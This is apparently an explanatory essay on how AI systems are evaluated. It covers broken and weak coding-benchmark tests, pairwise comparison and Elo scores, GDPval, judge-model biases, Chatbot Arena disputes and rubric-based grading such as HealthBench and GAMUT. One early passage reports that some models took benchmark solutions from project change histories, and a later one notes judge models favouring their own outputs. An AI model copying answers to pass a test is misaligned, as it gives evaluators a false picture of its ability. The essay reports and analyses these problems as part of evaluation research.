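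OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems in several programming languages. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI summarised the share of broken tasks as about 30%. The faults were overly strict tests, descriptions that leave out requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests too weak to catch incomplete work.

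The best models must have passed many of the broken tasks, because they had already scored 80.3%. Without passing any, they could have scored at most 73% by the agents' count of broken tasks, or 66% by the engineers'. Weak tests explain some of this, and copying may explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' change histories.

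OpenAI conducted both audits and sells models that are ranked on these tests. Faults in the tests make its models' failures look less serious. However, it published specific examples that anyone can check, and it criticised one test it had helped create and another it had recommended.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Weak tests, by contrast, inflate scores by accepting incorrect outputs. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined three systems' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed with their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of these patches failed.

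They then used a language model to write tests on which a patch and the developers' version behaved differently. They found such a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches, inspected 77 of these by hand, and judged 28.6% of the 77 to be certainly wrong. One faulty patch was for sympy, a mathematics program that, in one mode, reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch switched off the check in that mode, so sympy no longer reported imaginary coordinates when they were present. Wang and colleagues estimate that errors of both kinds had raised the systems' scores by about 6 points.

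In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The stronger suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

Not all of these rejected patches are clearly wrong. One problem asks for a database tool to pass a password to another program in a new way. The developers' patch first converts the password to text. Another 25 patches skip this step and passed the original tests, but they fail a new test that uses a number as the password. The conversion is a sensible precaution, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. By OpenAI's standards, the new test might itself be faulty. Yu's team tried to avoid such cases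 by having a language model find and loosen tests that were too specific to the developers' solution.

Other evidence suggests that stronger tests reject some correct programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, the collection of short Python problems, which found that only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites another study, in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed in their code from the developers' patches. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting how many valid patches a new test keeps as well as how many faults it finds. A test writer who measures only the fall in f won't notice a fall in s.

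*Probe to Generate* (2026) measures the weakness of tests without relying on submitted patches. It makes a small change to the developers' correct patch that alters what the program does, then runs the original tests. If they still pass, part of the intended behaviour is untested. In a problem from the web framework Django, the tests checked how one function handled special characters but never ran a second function that depended on it, so a patch could break the second function and still pass.

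### Choosing questions with one short answer

Many evaluators avoid these problems by asking only questions with one short answer, as OpenAI's SimpleQA and BrowseComp tests do. According to Chandak and colleagues, the tests' creators told question writers to ask for answers that were "single, indisputable, short" and wouldn't change over time. On such questions a good matcher brings s close to 1 and f close to 0, so the score is close to the true accuracy. The scoring is also easy to repeat, as it is for IFEval. These are strong reasons to use such questions when comparing how well models recall facts or solve numerical problems.

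But this selection changes what the test measures. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half their questions when they removed those that had several answers or made sense only with the options, and the remainder leaned towards science and mathematics. Xu and colleagues observe that developers often leave problems with complex or verbal answers out of both training and testing. They also found that models trained on questions with easily checked answers did poorly on those with hard-to-check answers. Translation, summaries, long proofs and most programming don't fit the format.

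A correct short answer can also hide bad work. A model that makes two errors that cancel out gets full credit, which matters to anyone who needs the argument as well as the number. A model that reliably finds short answers may often be good at longer work too, but that needs separate evidence, since the ranking of models changed when Chandak and colleagues just removed the options from the same questions. A short-answer test on the Mill Bridge story could show that a model can answer that the bridge will close for eight months, but not whether its one-sentence summary would report the closure or the council's vote.

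## What does comparing two outputs measure?

An evaluator who can't write a complete answer key can instead show someone two outputs for the same input and ask which is better. People can often make this pairwise comparison even when they couldn't write a good output themselves. For example, a mourner who doesn't know how to begin a eulogy may know at once which of two drafts she would want read.

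A judge comparing two outputs also doesn't have to put a number on quality. The participant in Ought's prize who made up percentages for the usefulness of papers might still have been able to say which of two papers was more useful. Judges use scales differently, too. If one judge gives two summaries 9 and 7 out of 10 and a stricter judge gives them 6 and 4, both prefer the first summary.

A careful evaluator gives both systems the same input and hides their names from the judge, who may favour a famous company's model if he recognises it. She also shows the outputs in random order, in case the judge leans towards whichever comes first. She allows ties because a judge who sees no difference would otherwise have to guess, and a guess looks the same as a preference in the results.

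### From votes to scores

Twenty systems make 190 pairs, so evaluators usually condense the votes into one score per system. The Bradley-Terry model does this by assuming that the difference between two scores determines how often one system beats the other. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. If they are equal, each system wins half the time. If A leads by 100 points, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^−0.25), or about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 gives 91%. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so a score has meaning only in relation to the others.

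An evaluator fits the scores to the recorded votes by maximum likelihood. If A wins 64 of 100 comparisons with B, the fitted gap is 100 points. The original Elo method instead adjusts the scores after every game. It moves points from the loser to the winner, and moves more after an upset. Leaderboards often call both kinds of score "Elo".

The model can also predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This prediction assumes that a single number can describe each system, an assumption that fails if judges want different things.

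### Three readers and no winner

Suppose three summaries of the Mill Bridge story are all correct, but A gives the length of the closure, B mentions the shuttle bus and C gives the cost. A driver ranks them A, B, C. A shopkeeper on the east bank ranks them B, C, A, and an auditor ranks them C, A, B.

| Pair | Driver | Shopkeeper | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
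| B and C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
| C and A | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

Each summary wins three of its six votes, so the fitted scores are equal. The model predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, but one summary in each pair gets 67% of the votes. Someone who saw only the scores would think the readers had found the summaries equally good, even though each reader has a clear favourite. Adding a thousand more readers of each type would not change the scores.

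The scores can also change even if nobody's preferences do. Without summary C, A would lead B by 120 points because it wins two of the three votes between them. With C included, A would still lead B by about 100 points if the evaluator showed that pair ten times as often as each of the other two pairs.

No ranking would satisfy the readers in this case, because whichever summary the evaluator puts first, two of the three readers prefer the same alternative. Separate results for drivers, shopkeepers and auditors would be more useful than a combined score. Real votes seldom split so neatly, though, and a single score loses little information if most judges broadly agree.

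### Judging houses in Minecraft

Comparisons have been most useful where nobody could write a checker. The 2022 MineRL BASALT competition had four such tasks in Minecraft, a block-building video game. An agent had to find a cave, make a beautiful waterfall and photograph it, pen animals next to a village house, or build a new house in the style of the village. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 63 teams received more than 600 hours of recorded human play but no reward function (a program that scores what an agent does).

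After the deadline, workers on a crowdsourcing site watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one or called a draw. They had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and explain every choice. The organisers read the explanations and discarded 417 answers they judged low quality (about 12%), leaving 3,049 from 65 workers. They turned these into scores with TrueSkill, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each score is, and put the scores for the four tasks on a common scale.

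| Player | Village house | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First expert human | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Second expert human | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, in second place | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' imitation baseline | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The baseline was a model already trained on Minecraft, which the organisers fine-tuned to imitate the recorded play. It did better than random actions but far worse than the human players. GoUp led in house-building partly because it wrote the steps in code, with fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. The judges saw only the videos, so they couldn't reward a team for how its agent had learned.

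This was awkward for the organisers, who had set up the competition to encourage learning from human feedback. The team KAIROS followed that aim closely, combining demonstrations with people's preferences between videos, but averaged −0.36, slightly below the baseline. The organisers had foreseen the problem and set aside research prizes for interesting methods, and KAIROS won one.

A draw between two attractive houses counts the same as a draw between two agents that wandered around and built nothing. Judges called a draw in 28% of comparisons for the cave task and 44% for the animal pen and the house, down from 80% in the 2021 competition. Milani and colleagues note that the drop may be due to the change from hired contractors to crowdsourced workers as judges, so the draw rate may depend as much on the judges as on the agents.

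Including two people and a random agent made the scores easier to interpret. Without them, a reader would know that GoUp beat the other teams but not that it fell well short of a competent player. A reader still can't tell from the scores whether any of GoUp's houses had a roof.

### Comparing professional work

OpenAI used the same approach for office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request, usually some files, and the work a professional delivered, such as a legal document, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. On 220 of the tasks, other members of the occupation compared the professional's work with a model's without being told which was which.

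A model can win here with a slide deck completely different from the professional's, because the professional's version isn't an answer key. Judging these 220 tasks was slow, but quicker than doing them. A judge's first assessment averaged 109 minutes, compared with the 404 minutes that professionals reported for the task itself.

For each model, the team collected three outputs per task and had three people judge each one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in this first round, with judges rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Judges could sometimes guess who had written an output because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

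Scores rose quickly after that. GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025, a figure Arora discusses in *GDPVAL* (2025). In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures combine wins and ties, so judges may have preferred GPT-5.5's work in fewer than 84.9% of comparisons.

A comparison with professionals becomes less informative once the best models win or tie nearly every time. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested replacing the professionals' work with that of stronger models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* compares models' work on the 220 tasks in blind pairs and converts the results to Elo scores. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported scores from the second version of this test of 1,747.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,759.6 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,493.7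 for GPT-5.5. By the formula above, Sol should win about 81% of comparisons with GPT-5.5 and about 48% with Fable 5. But these scores don't show how any of the models compares with a professional. OpenAI's result tables for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, don't include either version of GDPval.

### Good enough, and for what reason?

A win rate doesn't show whether either output was usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks where it had lost to a professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% for catastrophic failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but the professional's was better. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better.

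A win rate counts all these losses equally. A company that needs a passable first draft could use much of the work that lost, while a hospital would care mainly about the 3%. To find out what share of a system's work is acceptable, an evaluator has to judge each output separately, as Patwardhan's team did with the losses.

Models with different strengths can also get the same percentage. When Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons, they found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. A longer prompt, with instructions to check the work and look at every page as an image, got rid of the squares and raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage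 points. Someone who needed only the calculations might not have noticed any improvement.

Comparing outputs separately on each quality can reveal such differences. Artificial Analysis (2026) does this in AA-Briefcase, its test of long office tasks. Overall, GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to winning about 63% of the time. Astra scored higher than Sol on analysis but lower on presentation, where Sol led all models. Evaluators can go further and score an output against a list of criteria.

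Good results on GDPval also depend on a clear request. Judges considered 89% of the tasks well specified. In a separate experiment, the team cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 then did worse against the professionals.

### When a model is the judge

Expert comparisons that take over an hour each are expensive, so evaluators often use judge models instead. Patwardhan and colleagues built one from GPT-5 to compare GDPval outputs and measured how well it agreed with the experts. They scored each verdict as 1 if the judge preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts H and A is then

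1 − |H − A|

so opposite preferences score 0, and a preference against a tie scores 0.5. The judge model's average agreement with an expert was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts.

Tossing a coin would score 50%, so these percentages understate the relative gap between the judge model and the experts. The model scores 15.7 points above chance and the experts score 20.8 points above it, which means the model achieves about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

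A judge model could agree with individual experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that for every pair, 80% of experts prefer the same output. Two randomly chosen experts would then agree 68% of the time, but a judge that always gave the majority's answer would agree with a random expert 80% of the time. This judge model agreed with experts less often than they agreed with each other.

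The judge agreed with the experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own responses. The lower agreement may be partly because strong outputs are harder to tell apart from the professionals' work, which also lowers agreement between experts. But difficulty alone wouldn't explain why the judge came closest to the experts' level of agreement on work from other companies.

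Removing names does little to prevent this bias, since a model can favour its own style without identifying the author. An evaluator could use a judge from a company with no model in the comparison, or several judges from different companies, and check the verdicts against human ones. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and call their automated judge experimental. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge couldn't grade them reliably. For example, it had no internet access and couldn't recognise sounds other than speech.

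If a judge model favours the first output it reads, the evaluator can show it every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements. Suppose the judge picks the better output in 70% of pairs and whichever output comes first in the other 30%. If system X always comes first, X wins all of that 30%. Random order gives X about half of those pairs, which is fair on average but adds noise. With both orders, the judge's two verdicts differ on exactly those pairs, so the evaluator can record them as ties and measure the bias.

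A preference for long outputs is harder to remove because length is part of the output. An evaluator can estimate how much the judge rewards extra words and subtract that amount, but this also penalises answers that are longer because they contain something useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports length-adjusted scores of 63.4% for Astra and 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a health test graded by another OpenAI model. The table gives only the adjusted scores, so it doesn't show how large the adjustment was.

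### Who votes on public leaderboards?

Chatbot Arena uses pairwise comparison on a far larger scale. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes the voters as a large community of "model enthusiasts" and says the scores now influence billions of dollars of investment.

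Visitors choose the requests as well as the winners, so a high score shows that a model pleases these people on the things they like to ask. GDPval's nurses and lawyers might vote differently. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may be overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site, so they do better there than elsewhere.

A win rate also doesn't show how voters divide. Model X wins 60% of the time if 60% of voters always prefer it and the rest always prefer model Y, or if every voter prefers X on 60% of requests. In the first case a company might offer both models and let people choose, while in the second it would do better to find out which requests suit which model.

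In the best-known criticism of the Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. One company tested 27 private versions. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the published votes are an unbiased sample, but a company that publishes only its highest score is selecting partly for luck with voters. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

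The site's operators dispute this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They point out that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose spread the critics had chosen arbitrarily. They estimate that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. They say that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that they published this policy in March 2024.

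A rough calculation supports the operators on the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 identical models would then score about 14 points too high on average, which is close to LMArena's figure of 11. Gaining 100 points by picking the best of ten versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance would produce with that many votes.

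Chance matters more when there are fewer votes. The critics submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena replied that the two results are consistent because their margins of error, about 20 to 27 points, overlap. That is true, but a company allowed to withhold the lower score would still have gained 15 points over it.

Versions of a model can also differ in ways that more votes won't correct. LMArena argues that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best version is good. "Better" here means more popular with the Arena's voters. If they prefer one version for its cheerful tone, new votes won't remove its lead, and that version may be no more useful to a lawyer who wants a contract checked.

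LMArena promised to state that every company may test several versions, and to mark which models it has retired. If a company tests more than ten versions at once, LMArena will treat the published score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. These changes address lucky scores and unclear rules, but don't change how voters are chosen.

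## Can a rubric define a good answer without listing every good answer?

An evaluator can use a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry points, to judge one output instead of comparing two. Unlike a reference answer, which is a single correct answer, a rubric describes what correct answers have in common, so two answers that share almost no words can both get full marks.

### A rubric for one question

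Suppose a shopkeeper on the east bank has read the Mill Bridge story and asks, "What will the closure mean for my shop?" Here are three possible answers.

- A: "Customers from across the river won't be able to use Mill Bridge for eight months, so expect fewer of them. The council has promised a free shuttle bus. Find out where it will stop and put the times in your window."
- B: "Plan for eight lean months. A few regulars will take the free shuttle, but many won't bother, so start offering deliveries now."
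- C: "The council voted 5 to 2 to close Mill Bridge after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. It will reopen in two months, and a free shuttle bus will run until then."

The table scores them with a small rubric.

| Criterion | Points if met | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the closure will last eight months | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mentions the free shuttle bus | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
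| Suggests something the shop could do | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Contradicts the story | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Total | | 10 | 10 | −2 |

Each answer's score is its total divided by the 10 points available, so A and B get 100% and C gets −20%, which many evaluators would raise to zero. Answer C reads well and most of its facts are right, but it is wrong about what the shopkeeper most needs to know.

The third criterion accepts any suggestion, including ones the rubric's author never thought of, so a short list of criteria can cover a very large set of correct answers. But the marker must decide whether an answer like "hope for the best" counts as a suggestion.

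### Writing and marking

Some rubrics are general and apply the same criteria to every question, while others are specific to one question. *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds for creative writing and reports. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a specific rubric for the key information each request called for and a general one for qualities such as fluency and creativity.

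A criterion can have a yes-or-no answer or a scale. Scales seem fairer to an answer that half meets a criterion, but markers use them less consistently. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of long research reports, judge models' agreement with people was about 20 points higher when the only options were "met" and "not met" than when there was also a middle option. Some of that gain comes from chance, because markers who guess will agree more often with two options than with three.

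Most large tests use a judge model to mark answers. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites work by Huynh and colleagues, which found that typical examples, added context and a separate request for each criterion tended to improve such a judge's agreement with people, while more complicated rubrics reduced it.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, in 2025, and several later tests have copied its method. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and a judge model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a response meets. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows with search results. The grading used 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per summary. About 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and nearly 30% described something a response should avoid.

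*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the data OpenAI had collected to check the judge, GPT-4.1. Of the project's 262 physicians, 186 had marked model responses against 34 shared criteria, producing 60,896 verdicts. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with the physicians' and reported a macro F1 of 0.709.

For the verdict "met", F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that physicians also gave and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge also gave. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" with the F1 for "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

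GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with each other. Physicians who marked the same response against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness explain little of this, since the identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but no higher when the medical evidence was uncertain. Clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement even where the evidence is unsettled, but only modestly, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

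Because physicians' time is expensive, *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics written by models. The researchers split physicians' rubrics for 254 HealthBench conversations into single requirements and had a judge model count how many of them other rubrics covered. One general rubric for all conversations covered 4.2% of the requirements. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from the questions alone covered 40.8%. The team's own system, which searches medical websites and checks its draft against what it finds, covered 50.2%.

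Only about 29% of the requirements in that system's rubrics matched anything in the physicians' rubrics. Some of the others may be sensible additions, but the comparison can't distinguish those from bad ones.

### GAMUT

Some sets of correct answers are hard to describe with independent yes-or-no criteria. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, a good answer has to name several, but no particular dish is required. If someone asks how to cook one of them, the order of the steps matters. A judge model could score the answer as a whole, but its scores would be less consistent.

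*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating the description of a good answer from the list that the judge uses. Its test, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, most taken with smart glasses. One photograph shows a plate of jollof rice, and the question is what the dish is, what its key ingredients are and how cooks prepare it.

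The upper level, called a meta-rubric, sorts the content of a good answer into items. Each item is Answer-Critical, Valuable or Context, in descending order of importance, and has one of five types. Fixed rules turn each type into simple checks:

- Simple knowledge is a single fact, such as the name of the dish. It becomes one check.
- A strict list contains items that are all required, such as the core ingredients. Each becomes a check.
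- A flexible list contains acceptable options, of which an answer needs only some. It becomes a check of the form "mention at least N of the following", plus extra credit for naming more.
- A process is a series of steps. Each step becomes a check, and another check covers their order.
- A relationship is a connection or contrast between things, such as how one option compares with another. It becomes a check for the related thing and one for each aspect of the connection.

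A rubric can also check a list or process for an overall pattern, for example that a dish made with various meats always uses a red one.

Suppose an Answer-Critical flexible list has seven dishes and a minimum of two. The rules produce one Answer-Critical check for naming at least two dishes, and seven Valuable checks, one for each dish. The first check accepts all 120 ways to choose two or more dishes from the seven. For lists of more than seven, the rules replace the individual checks with checks for higher minimums, because dozens of minor checks would outweigh the other checks.

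The order check applies only to the steps an answer includes. An answer that gives steps one, two and four in that order passes the check and loses credit only for omitting step three. An answer that puts step four before step two fails it, even if it includes every step.

The judge gives each check one of four verdicts. With M checks met, P partly met, S missing and C contradicted, the score for each level of importance is

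(M + ½P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

An answer that meets six of ten checks, partly meets two, misses one and contradicts one scores (6 + 1 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 1 + 2), or about 45%. If it had left out the fact it contradicted, it would have scored 70%. The final score gives Answer-Critical checks a weight of 60%, Valuable checks 30% and Context checks 10%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested. The table shows five of them. The last column is for a version of the test in which the question names the subject, so the model doesn't have to recognise it in a photograph.

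| Model | Score (%) | Checks missing (%) | Checks contradicted (%) | Score without photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 29.2 | 4.1 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 38.6 | 2.6 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 39.8 | 8.7 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 68.3 | 8.3 | 17.7 |

Models lost credit mostly for omissions. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest checks of any model but left out more than Gemini did. A reader who wanted a short, reliable answer might prefer Claude's, but GAMUT measures completeness.

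Flexible lists, which need more structure than a flat list of required facts, appear in 86% of the questions used by Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues. The researchers claim that a flat list would be wrong for 98% of the questions, but that figure is too high because it counts every question with at least one item that isn't simple knowledge. Those items include strict lists, which the researchers' own rules turn into a flat list of required facts without losing anything.

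Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the rubrics, which people then revised in two rounds, and it was the main judge. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged instead, the ranking was identical and no score moved by more than 1.8 points, so Gemini wasn't scoring its own answers generously. But both judges used the same rubrics. If Gemini had filled the drafts with the kind of facts it tends to mention, and the revisers had left them in, changing the judge would not reveal that bias.

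### Two checks on rubric scores

Liu and colleagues tested whether experts accept rubric scores. One model answered 100 writing requests, half creative and half for reports, and three judge models scored the answers with the rubrics. Three experts then read each judge's score and reasons and recorded whether they agreed with both. On average, the experts agreed with both 90.3% of the time.

This suggests only that experts seldom object to such scores on answers from that one model. The experts saw the judge's score before giving their opinion, and a plausible explanation can persuade someone who would have given a different score on their own. The margin of error on a figure of 90% is about 6 points either way with 100 cases and about 8 with 50, so the results of 89.3% for creative writing and 91.3% for reports don't show that reports are easier to judge.

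Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a different check in *UEval*, using their rubrics to score the reference answers that the rubrics were based on. Their test has 1,000 questions that call for both text and images, and 10,417 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each rubric from the question and a reference answer, and people revised it. The reference answers' average scores ranged from 93.1 to 96.2 out of 100 across the four closed tasks, such as explaining a textbook diagram, and from 87.7 to 90.6 across the four open-ended tasks, such as showing how to draw a cartoon cat.

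Li, Yin and colleagues think the open-ended answers scored lower because they contain several images, which are harder for the judge to assess. Across all tasks, the images in the reference answers scored 87.8 and the text 96.8, which fits that explanation. But the scores don't show whether the marks were lost to the judge's mistakes or to criteria that a good answer doesn't need to meet. Either way, a good answer to an open-ended question can lose about a tenth of the marks, even when the rubric came from that answer.

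The team also had people mark about 100 responses from GPT-5-Thinking, and their marks matched the judge's on roughly 90% of the criteria. The sample is reasonable for one model, but it doesn't show whether the judge is as accurate on the much weaker images other models produced.

### Good answers that the author didn't foresee

A rubric based on one answer can turn that answer's accidental features into requirements. If someone had based the shopkeeper's rubric on answer A, the third criterion might have been "Suggests displaying the shuttle times". Answer B would then have scored 80%, even though its advice is just as good.

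Some of UEval's criteria describe one good answer and exclude others. One question is why people can stand on the Statue of Liberty, and the response must include a realistic picture. According to the rubric, the picture should show people behind the windows of the crown, but a picture of the empty viewing platform would answer the question just as well. Li, Yin and colleagues kept only criteria that every reviewer approved, but they designed the rubrics to reward responses similar to the reference answers. High scores for the reference answers therefore don't show how the rubrics treat good answers that differ from them. To find out, an evaluator could have several people answer the question independently and see which good answers lose marks.

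GAMUT reduces the problem by drawing on about ten website excerpts per question and accepting any sufficient selection from a list. The rubric doesn't have to list whole answers, but it still has to list every acceptable option. An answer that names two genuine dishes outside the seven listed fails the Answer-Critical check.

Rigid criteria may be common even in experts' rubrics. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, used five language models to look for faults in HealthBench Professional, a later test with 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. A majority of the models classed 55.9% of the criteria as too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing. But the models often differed on which criteria were faulty, and no clinicians checked the results, so the true figure could be much lower.

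Dixit and Hosseini also recommend splitting criteria that begin "at least one of the following". Suppose such a criterion is worth 6 points and lists three options. A response with one option gets all 6 points, but it gets only 2 if the criterion is split into three worth 2 points each. When the researchers split these criteria and had the same judge mark the same responses again, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points. They acknowledge that the original wording may have been what its author intended. If one option is enough, splitting penalises a good answer for leaving out the others. GAMUT's rules avoid this by keeping the minimum as a single check and crediting the extras as less important.

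### Answers that pass every check

Separate criteria can miss how the parts of an answer fit together. Suppose a reply to the shopkeeper says, "The closure will last eight months. Put the free shuttle's times in your window, and shut the shop until the bridge reopens." It meets all three positive criteria and doesn't contradict the story, so it scores 100%, but the two pieces of advice make no sense together.

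An evaluator can add criteria about the whole answer. GAMUT checks order and overall patterns, and UEval checks, for example, whether each picture in a series builds on the one before. But nobody can write a criterion for every possible false statement. GAMUT penalises a contradiction only when it concerns a fact on the checklist, so an invented claim about anything else doesn't lower the score. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted false statements into medical answers and reports that rubrics have this kind of blind spot.

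The alternative is an overall judgement without a rubric, which can miss even more. Chen, Maiga and colleagues gave a judge model pairs of medical responses that were identical except for one serious error in the second, such as a missing warning. Without a rubric, the judge preferred the correct response in 18.5% of pairs and nearly always called the rest a tie. With the team's rubrics, it preferred the correct response about twice as often, in 38.2% of pairs, but still called the other 61.8% ties.

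### Who decides the weights?

The weights in a rubric are value judgements. With the shopkeeper's rubric, an answer that gives the length of the closure and mentions the shuttle gets 8 points, while one that gives the length and offers a suggestion gets 7. If the rubric's author had thought a suggestion more important than the shuttle and swapped their weights, the second answer would have scored higher. Chen, Maiga and colleagues describe the weights their system assigns as heuristic and didn't test alternatives.

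The usual reply is that a rubric at least makes these judgements visible. When someone votes for one of two outputs, nobody can see how she weighed accuracy against style. With a rubric, the weights are written down, so anyone who dislikes them can change them and recalculate the scores.

GAMUT's published averages allow a rough version of this. If all three levels of importance had equal weight, two pairs of neighbours among the 14 models would swap places and the other ten would keep their ranks. The choice of weights matters more to someone who cares mainly about the extra detail, since Claude Opus 4.8 falls from third to fifth on the Valuable checks alone. When Dixit and Hosseini split all the combined criteria in HealthBench Professional, the scores of six models changed by up to about 3 points, but their order stayed the same. Weights therefore seem to matter less for ranking models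 that are far apart than for deciding whether a particular answer passes.

### What does each criterion mean?

A judge still has to interpret every line of a rubric, and some lines leave much more room for interpretation than others. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts reviewed each of 100 samples. Judge models agreed with the majority of experts 78% to 84% of the time on whether the work addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on how clearly it could be carried out. The judge models were also stricter than the experts about whether a response had met a criterion, probably because the two groups treated partial success differently.

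*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found the same pattern when five judge models and three people marked the same answers with different rubrics. On a rubric with verifiable criteria, the models' agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other. On two subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high.

The choice of judge therefore matters most for open-ended work. Li, Yin and colleagues had six judge models score the same GPT-5-Thinking responses. The scores ranged from 80.0 to 85.5 for questions about landmarks and from 45.4 to 74.3 for guides to using technology.

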